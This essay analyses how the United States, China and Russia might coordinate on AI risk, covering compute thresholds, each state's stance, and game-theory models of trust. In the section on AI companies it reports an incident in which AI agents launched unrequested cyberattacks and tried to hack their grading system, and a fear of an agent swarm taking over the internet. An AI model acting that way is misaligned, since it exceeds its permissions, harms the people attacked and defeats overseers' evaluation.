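# Coordinating the United States, China and Russia on AI risk: distrust, disputed leadership and the inclusion of other states

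## What the three powers would have to agree on, and what each brings

International coordination on AI risk is governments' effort to agree on measures against large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such harm could come from a loss of human control, catastrophic misuse, or a war set off by AI systems or the race to build them. The United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Russia builds none, but it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and, like the other two, a permanent seat and a veto on the United Nations Security Council. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) found that most existing efforts to govern AI go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Few cover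 the development of the strongest systems or their military use.

### Dangers that cross borders

Operators lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct or stop it. One possible result that Wilkinson and colleagues list is cascading failures in AI-run power grids, transport networks or financial systems, on a scale that could paralyse whole regions. A government can regulate only the laboratories on its own soil, but a failure at a laboratory abroad may still affect it.

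Misuse by third parties is even harder to contain within one country. A small group that wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, wherever its developer is based. Many strong models are "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the five best open-weight models in August. Neither American nor Chinese safeguards do anything to prevent misuse of models downloaded from the other country.

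*How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Between nuclear powers, the larger worry is that one state will misread another's behaviour. An older essay from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone designed to operate autonomously. If it strayed into another state's waters, that state would have to guess whether the cause was a fault or an attack. Every nuclear-armed state keeps its nuclear command systems secret, so it is uncertain how much they use AI. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, write that AI now clearly contributes to many of these systems, but they assume that it mainly supports maintenance, training simulators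 and routine monitoring, and stays out of launch decisions.

The race itself is also dangerous. Testing takes time, and a developer or ministry that expects its rival to skip tests has a reason to skip them too. CSET warned that militaries could rush to field systems that are "unsafe, untested or unreliable". A state that slows down alone falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's systems.

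These dangers can also trigger one another. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a cyberattack that starts a market panic, or an infrastructure breakdown that allows further attacks.

Some people doubt that all this requires an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers an alternative in which the United States keeps its lead through strict export controls on AI chips and very strong protection of its models against theft. Washington could then control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while. The argument depends on the size of the lead, and in August 2026 BOFIT cited a gap of only about seven months between the leading American and Chinese models. An American lead also would not reduce the risk of a Russian or Chinese military accident.

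### From shared terms to limits on development

Governments could agree on very little or on a great deal. From the least demanding to the most, the main options are these:

1. Shared vocabulary: officials settle what words such as "incident" or "autonomous" mean in each language.
2. Hotline: a direct line carries urgent warnings, like the one for serious AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026.
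3. Exchange of testing methods: engineers show each other how they look for dangerous abilities and faults, without handing over the system itself.
4. Notification of large training runs: a government tells the others before a developer on its territory trains a model above an agreed size.
5. Limits on military use: each state rules out certain uses, for example letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch.
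6. Limits on development: states cap the size of training runs, or forbid some kinds of system until developers can show that they are safe.

A hotline or an advance notice is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other but does not restrict what they may build. Such proposals predate the current generation of models. CSET recommended that American, Chinese and Russian policymakers start with common definitions, then hold unofficial talks among experts and develop shared testing methods, and only later open channels for exchanging safety research.

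Even modest steps carry a risk, because an army that learns from its rival how to make AI more reliable can also field AI weapons sooner, as CSET conceded. The United States accepted a similar risk during the Cold War. It developed permissive action links, cryptographic locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and offered to share them, reasoning that an accident with a rival's weapon would be a disaster for both sides. Failsafe mechanisms for AI might be comparable, although a state could take what the other offers and give nothing back.

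States need not move up the list one step at a time. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will move the United States and China at all, and think that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. They point to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, after which governments agreed on international norms for nuclear safety. They advise preparing treaty texts in advance, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and building diplomatic back-channels now. If they are right, a demanding agreement could come quite suddenly after a long period with almost no agreement. They add that crises have often produced bad rules, and that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions and technical tools that exist beforehand.

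### Training compute and why rules tend to start with chips

A duty to report "large" training runs, or a cap on them, needs something that both sides can measure. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written as a power of ten. To a first approximation:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

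A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If it sustains 40% of that speed, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. Runs of this size are visible because they take a great deal of hardware and electricity.

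Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous an AI system is. Scher and Thiergart would prefer rules based on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. They use compute instead because the science of AI safety is not yet good enough to support such rules, and because the size of a training run is sometimes a fair proxy for risk.

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set in minutes, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few firms can make the best ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. This is why export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) concentrate on chips and the machines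 that make them, and why the states that host the chip factories would have a say in any agreement. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Where export controls have already concentrated the chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part.

The method has weak points, and some of them are getting worse:

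- Developers learn to do more with less. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A fixed threshold lets more dangerous systems through each year.
- Developers can split a training run across many sites. On the arithmetic above, six centres with 5,000 chips each could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three months if the links between them cost no speed. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small centres.
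- Chips leak. The research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts its median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the computing power China had. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the true share could be well below or above that.
- The stock keeps growing. The new computing capacity that chipmakers sell worldwide doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI found in October 2026, so there is more to count each quarter.

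Scher and Thiergart add that rules may eventually have to cover what happens after the main training run, including running finished models day to day. But chips are still the part of AI development that outsiders can see best, and a state's share of them is a reasonable first measure of what it could build.

### How the three states compare

Russian politicians count their country among the contenders in AI. Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information-policy committee of Russia's lower house, named three countries in the AI race while presenting a new AI law in July: China, the United States and Russia. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes the remark and disputes it at length. German Gref, head of the state bank Sber, gave a more modest assessment in September. He put Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones and feared the gap would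 last, as the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reported in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*.

| | United States | China | Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI models | In the lead | About 7 months behind the United States | About 6 months behind China, on Gref's estimate | BOFIT, August 2026; Говорит Москва, September 2026 |
| Share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Small; all countries other than the United States and China share about 18% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
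| Nuclear warheads, including retired ones | 5,042 | 620 | 5,420 | Kristensen and Korda, January 2026 |
| Usable nuclear warheads | 3,700 | 620 | 4,400 | Kristensen and Korda, January 2026 |
| Permanent Security Council seat | Yes | Yes | Yes | UN Charter |

China is much closer to the United States in models than in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A large new Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A freeze on chips at today's numbers would therefore preserve the American advantage, while a cap on the size of single training runs would constrain the United States first, because it has the most chips.

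Gref's estimate of six months is probably generous to Russia. His bank makes GigaChat, the best-known Russian model, and so has an interest in the answer. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GigaChat failed at rather basic tasks. bne IntelliNews, which reports these tests, also puts the combined capacity of all Russian data centres at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as one American site near Memphis. Unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

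In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres of Sber and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, that held roughly 11% of the country's capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that most services are running again and that full repairs will take up to six months. Participants at a Russian information-security conference in September had already agreed that Russia would fall further behind the United States and China for lack of computing power, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev sees more fundamental problems than a shortage of chips: weak property rights and the concentration of power in a small circle, along with the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists.

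The ranking is different in nuclear arms, where Russia and the United States together hold about 83% of the world's usable warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty that limited their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States'. An agreement on AI in nuclear command could hardly work without Russia, although one on frontier models could work without Russian laboratories. Russia can also veto any Security Council resolution that would make either agreement legally binding.

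### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is distrust, since each government would have to believe promises it cannot easily check. Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that Washington had no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that Beijing could not let outsiders examine confidential models and training processes.

The three powers also disagree about who should lead. The United States has most of the chips, but that does not oblige China or Russia to accept American rules. Neither China nor Russia has a claim to lead that the other two powers clearly recognise.

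Some states outside the three powers make the chips or host the data centres, so an agreement that they ignored would leave gaps. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology and care more about getting access to it than about writing their own rules. These countries would want to know what they would gain by joining.

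## Three different expectations of where AI and world order are heading

The United States, China and Russia would also want to know what they would gain by joining an agreement. Their answers depend partly on their forecasts of how soon AI will surpass people, whether the country that gets there first will stay ahead, and how power will be spread among states. Two governments can therefore accept the same facts about today's technology and still value the same agreement very differently.

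### How a forecast changes the value of an agreement

Suppose a government has to choose between racing and an agreement that ends the race on equal terms. It counts the agreement as zero and expects both sides to keep it. In a very simple model:

value of racing = (2p − 1) × A − r × C

Here p is the government's estimate of its own chance of coming first, and A is what it would gain by coming first or lose by coming second. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is r, and C is the cost of that catastrophe. If the result is positive, the government races. With C set at 1,000, some invented figures give these results:

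| What the government expects | p | A | r | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will probably win a lasting advantage, and the danger is low | 70% | 100 | 1% | +30 |
| It will probably win, but the advantage will soon fade | 70% | 10 | 1% | −6 |
| It will probably win a lasting advantage, but the danger is higher | 70% | 100 | 5% | −10 |
| It will probably lose, the winner's advantage will last, and the danger is low | 30% | 100 | 1% | −50 |

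If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, both will race, although they cannot both be right. A government that expects to lose has the most to gain from an agreement, but only if the terms are equal. If the agreement locked in its inferior position, and the government valued that outcome at −60, it would do better to keep racing.

### How soon AI will surpass people

A short timeline makes an agreement more important but leaves less time to reach one. If a government expects AI to surpass people within two years, it has little use for a treaty that takes five years to negotiate and will prefer quick steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of large training runs. A government that expects AI to take thirty years to surpass people has time for a treaty but sees little reason to restrain a profitable industry now.

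Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if scaling laws held for only another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve steadily as developers use more computing power. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he saw progress speeding up drastically because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation.

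Political leaders have been vaguer. Donald Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describe AI as a race that somebody will win. Xi Jinping describes it as an engine of growth, and Vladimir Putin says algorithms will take on more responsibility as they spread. Bessent's language fits a short timeline, or at least a belief that the decisive period is near. Xi's and Putin's language could also fit a change that takes decades, in which access to the technology matters more than who reaches a particular level first.

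### Whether the first to arrive stays ahead

The argument for a lasting first-mover advantage is that if AI systems can help build better AI systems, a country with a small lead can use it to pull further away. Murrell (2025), in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". Murrell notes how much depends on the word "might" in that essay.

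Some believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would gain irreversible dominance. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this belief was one reason the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that no one ever specified the advantages China was expected to gain by reaching AGI first.

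Experience so far gives the idea limited support. The United States introduced broad chip controls in October 2022, yet the best Chinese models were only about seven months behind in August 2026. But if AI began to speed up its own development only this summer, as Amodei believes, the earlier record is weak evidence of what will happen next.

It is also unclear what a lead would consist of. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. A country whose model scores highly on benchmarks still has to find the minerals, build the factories and organise the military units to make and use drones. For Bauschard, the relevant question is whether one side can do something the other cannot counter, and for how long.

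The belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warns that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. A large American lead might make China keener on an agreement, but it might also prompt China to take such steps while it still could.

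### American primacy, two leading powers, or many

A government that expects to remain the strongest has little reason to accept limits negotiated among equals. It would rather lead and set the rules itself. Anthropic argued similarly in a May 2026 paper on AI leadership that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI.

If the United States and China are going to be the two leading powers, a deal between them comes first, and other states can join later or accept the result. Bessent's description of the new US–China dialogue is close to this view. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a November speech in which he said the dialogue's purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

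Russia's 2023 foreign policy concept describes a move towards a multipolar world, in which several centres of power coexist. Chinese leaders also call for a multipolar world, although they negotiate with Washington on AI bilaterally. For a government that really expects many centres of power, a US–Chinese deal has much the same fault as American rules, because other states have to live with terms they did not help write.

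### Washington: win first, regulate lightly

American officials have described falling behind China as the main danger of AI. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported this view from Treasury Secretary Bessent in June. In September he went further, saying at an event held by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In the simple model, Bessent assigns an enormous value to A.

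Trump shares the premise. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that when asked in Ireland about slowing the industry, he said "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning would help with the risks. That last argument is weak because, although a lead may give American developers more room to be careful, it does not make their systems controllable, and a government that keeps racing to protect its lead never uses that room.

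On whether to regulate at all, Trump has given different answers:

- On 24 September, before a summit with Xi at the White House, Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added that China's position was the same, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) records. The two presidents nevertheless agreed at that summit on the incident channel.
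- In an interview that Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) covered on 9 November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails". The condition was that they must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which in Trump's account had no such restrictions.
- On 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The same speech called for care in managing AI's "bad elements", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

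These remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means light rules that Washington writes for itself and "robust regulation" means anything that could slow American companies. Trump has not said which rules he would put in each category. The claim about China is wrong. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports that China requires providers of many AI services to file their algorithms and security assessments with the government.

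Days before the Shenzhen speech, the US Commerce Department issued new licensing rules for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard says the rules were meant to keep China and other rivals from using American-designed chips in those countries. So Washington does favour strong government control over AI when that control limits its rivals' computing power. Beijing can easily see this as a US plan to stay ahead.

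Bessent's November speech was more cooperative in tone. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he warned that their interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

### The AI companies ask for a slower race

Pressure to slow AI development has come from the leading companies. On 12 September Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

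Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) adds that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government on the subject.

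However, Amodei does not dispute the administration's view of China. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take risks of losing control of AI that American companies avoid. Even if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard calls this claim more asserted than demonstrated, and thinks Amodei forgets his own warnings about loss of control when he turns to China. The second criticism is not quite fair, because the passage allows that Chinese developers might lose control.

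Amodei and Bessent thus agree on the value of coming first but differ on the danger of getting there, which is the difference between the first and third lines of the table. Their shared belief also limits Amodei's plan, because according to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. That lead is about seven months, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. To gain the rest, democracies would have to lengthen their lead through tighter export controls or get China to agree to slow down too. Tighter controls would probably make that agreement harder to get.

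Anthropic has pressed for such controls. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Murrell notes, with some irony, that the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Others think safety and speed conflict less than this debate suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that is right, the United States could adopt them without waiting for China. The estimate does not cover a pause or a large slowdown, and the essay notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

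### Beijing: human control and a right to develop

In Shenzhen, Xi urged China and the United States to work together against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi had also called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a Shanghai conference in July.

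Growth is just as prominent in Xi's speeches. At the APEC summit he called the digital economy and AI "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged members to use AI to upgrade their industries. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Xi also promised $20 million for APEC cooperation and new institutions in areas such as digital technology.

China linked the two themes in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system. It supported human control and risk-based testing, called for more help for developing countries, and opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. China has since proposed a world AI organisation.

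These principles suit China, which is close behind the United States in models but far behind in chips. China gives up little by promising to keep humans in control, whereas a freeze on chips would preserve the American advantage. Beijing therefore has reason to reject a freeze even if it takes the dangers as seriously as Washington does. It might be more open to a cap on the size of single training runs, which would bind American developers first.

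It is uncertain whether Xi wants any limits on development. Trump's remark that China also wished to leave things as they were is hard to reconcile with Xi's call for shared rules, unless those rules would cover standards and safety practices but not the pace of development. Xi's public remarks in Shenzhen are compatible with that reading.

Chinese leaders do not debate such questions in public, so evidence of disagreement inside the country comes mostly from below the top. Siddiqui and colleagues found several examples in documents from 2024 and earlier:

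- One draft AI law, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a new central authority for AI. A rival draft by other legal scholars would rely on existing bodies.
- An official standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard, then removed it from a later draft.
- The developer Zhipu signed the company pledges at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, although the Chinese government did not join the statement by governments.
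- Zhipu also argued that wide access to language models was a defence against harm, whereas the internet company Tencent stressed protecting models from theft.

This shows a range of views among lawyers, standards officials and companies. It does not reveal who in the leadership expects superintelligence, or when.

Chinese academics also doubt American motives. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests and political considerations behind the proposals in Amodei's June essay, and contrasts American companies' safety claims with their concrete interests. A reader who shares this suspicion will treat an American proposal to limit computing power as a business strategy, even if it is sincere.

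### Moscow: sovereignty without falling behind

Putin set out the Russian view on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Club, a yearly forum for foreign-policy experts. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026) reports his warning that algorithms tuned to serve particular people could strip others of their individuality. Putin called this possible result "digital totalitarianism" and said it would be as much of a dead end as the totalitarian societies of the past. He also mentioned AI systems that already make decisions on their own, including in military use.

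Putin accepted that technical progress cannot be stopped, but asked how states that increasingly depend on digital systems can keep their security and identity without cutting themselves off from global progress or falling behind. This problem is pressing for Russia because most of its main AI models are built on China's Qwen. A country in this position can reduce its dependence on the United States only by relying more on China.

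Russia has an interest in slowing the United States and China down, but also in refusing any agreement that makes their lead official. In the simple model, a state with almost no chance of coming first should welcome an agreement that ends the race. But an agreement that left the chips and the best models in American and Chinese hands would lock in Russia's inferior position. Moscow's talk of sovereignty and many centres of power serves both interests, though Russian officials may also believe it.

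### The dispute over the name "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would use the term "super intelligence" as an alternative to "artificial intelligence". He argued that the old term made the technology sound unreal. On 12 October the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), in which Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov called the American attempts to replace accepted terminology a "cause for concern".

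Alimov saw the new name as a departure from "human-centredness", the principle that people keep control over significant decisions and that AI serves humanity. He also tied it to an American strategy of technological dominance, under which technology and resources end up with a few states and corporations, sanctions become routine and the digital divide grows.

The complaint about human control has little support, since Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" in the same November speech in which he used the term "SI". The complaint about dominance has more support, because Trump and Bessent describe AI as a race for the United States to win. To Trump, the name makes the technology sound real and powerful, while Alimov takes it as a claim that the leading country has built something above everyone else.

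The name also makes it unclear what an agreement would cover. "Superintelligence" normally means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, and some news reports read the administration's "SI" that way. An agreement on "SI" might therefore apply to every chatbot and translation program, or only to systems well beyond the present ones. EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry used the words "super intelligence" when it recorded Trump's call for cooperation in Shenzhen. The ministry could quote the term without defining it, but a joint text would need one definition.

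### Agreement on risks, less agreement on remedies

The United States and China might want similar rules if they see similar dangers, and Siddiqui and colleagues provide a partial test of this. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to capture what each country tells its own people.

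The researchers marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance approach each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded how well the countries agreed on each topic and settled differences by discussion. Strong overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed. Moderate overlap meant a partly shared understanding with important differences, and weak overlap meant that the two sides' understanding or emphasis mostly differed.

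| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as labels on AI content; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
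| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

Seven of the eight risks had at least moderate overlap, but only eight of the thirteen remedies did. Controls on computing power, which most proposals to limit AI development rely on, had weak overlap.

The United States and China often meant different things even when they nominally wanted the same remedy. Both supported testing models for dangerous material, for example. In the American documents, the question was whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than it already is with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refused to print certain text could pass the Chinese test and still fail the American one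 if it helped a determined user step by step.

American and Chinese registration rules differed in a similar way. The American order of 2023 used training compute, with a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. China's system covered services that could mobilise the public or shape opinion, whatever their size. A joint register combining the two would cover different systems in each country. There was some movement in China, where scholars and industry experts writing draft laws considered thresholds based on computing power or capability.

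The comparison has limits. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the revoked 2023 order. Only three American companies appear, compared with a much wider range of Chinese ones, and the researchers did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages. They also caution that talks may not be most useful where the two countries agree. Because the 2023 order has been revoked, the two countries are probably further apart on remedies than they were in 2024.

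The Shenzhen summit fits this pattern. Trump and Xi both acknowledged that AI has dangers, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting did not describe any specific safety mechanism they had agreed on. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced would be a useful start, but officials would first have to agree on what the tests should look for.

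## How distrust blocks an agreement that all three might prefer

Even if officials settled what the tests should look for, and all three governments preferred an agreement to a race, they might still end up racing. The simple model of the value of racing assumed that both sides would keep an agreement. If they might not, each government has to estimate how likely the others are to cheat and how much it would lose if they did.

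### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two standard games from game theory describe this problem. In both, two states choose at the same time whether to race or hold back, and nobody can force either to keep a promise. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the state that receives it.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
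| Both states hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the other holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ in only one number, but it changes what each state should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. In the assurance game, a state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and races only if it fears that the rival will race.

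*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the assurance game with the story from Rousseau that gives it its other name, the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet one may still leave because he suspects another of misunderstanding the plan, being unable to resist a rabbit or distrusting someone else in the group.

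Governments have to change the payoffs to escape a prisoner's dilemma. They can punish cheating, or rely on repeated dealings in which a state that cheats loses future cooperation. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each state to become confident that the other will cooperate.

It is unclear whether the three powers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Bessent said nothing else would matter if China pulled away, which suggests he would rather win than have both sides hold back. A leader who thinks even the winner may lose control of its AI will value winning less, and could prefer mutual restraint. Stronger evidence of danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Xi's call for human control fits the assurance game, but a government that planned to cheat would probably say the same. Russia would give up little by holding back on frontier models,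 but more by holding back on military AI.

### How much trust restraint requires

The assurance payoffs in the table show how much trust a state needs. This is an illustration, and the numbers do not measure any real government's preferences. Let p be the probability, in one state's eyes, that its rival will hold back:

value of restraint = 4 × p

value of racing = 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Restraint is the better choice for a state only if p, the probability it assigns to the others also holding back, is above 0.5. At 60%, restraint has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.2, so the state holds back. At 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so the state races, even though it still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

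With a third state of equal weight, a breach by either rival defeats the agreement. A state that holds back gets 4 if both of the others do too and 0 if either one races. A state that races gets 3 if both of the others hold back and 1 otherwise. If the first state thinks each rival will comply with probability p, and treats their choices as independent, the chance that both comply is p × p. Restraint is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 0.5, so p has to exceed about 0.71. A state that trusts each rival at 60% would make a deal with either one alone but not with both, because it sees only a 36% chance that both will comply.

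Russia comes close to this description in nuclear command. In frontier models it is much weaker, and its breach would do less harm. Suppose the breach of a weak third state lowers the restrainer's payoff only from 4 to 3, and leaves the value of racing unchanged. If r is the trust in the weak state, then:

value of restraint = p × (3 + r)

trust needed in the main rival = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If the state's trust in the weak state (r) is 0.5, its trust in its main rival must be at least 0.67 for restraint to be the better choice. If r is 0.9, 0.53 is enough. If the weak state is certain to cheat, no amount of trust in the main rival makes restraint better, because restraint then yields at most 3, the same as racing alone. That last result depends heavily on how much damage a weak state can do. If its breach lowered the state's payoff by only half a point, the trust needed at r = 0.5 would fall from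 0.67 to 0.57.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives states apart more than anything else. The two-state example supports this:

| Situation | Payoff for holding back while the other races | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cheating by the rival is almost fatal | −10 | 0.92 |
| Early warning lets the state catch up quickly | 0.8 | 0.17 |

A government could sign an agreement with a rival it mostly distrusts if it could detect a breach early and recover from it. But if it expected the first superintelligence to decide the outcome of their rivalry, it would need to be nearly certain that the rival would comply.

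Each side also has to consider whether the other trusts it. Washington might believe that Beijing wants restraint but still expect it to race, because Beijing distrusts Washington. Jervis pointed out that voicing such suspicions makes them more likely to come true.

### Why assurances are hard to believe

Two states in an assurance game could tell each other so, and Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), found it "farfetched" that two states, or a few, would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. But no government can see which game its rival is playing. A government that wants to exploit an agreement has every reason to claim that it wants mutual restraint, so the claim by itself proves little.

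In Fearon's example from July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they knew Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it meant to fight.

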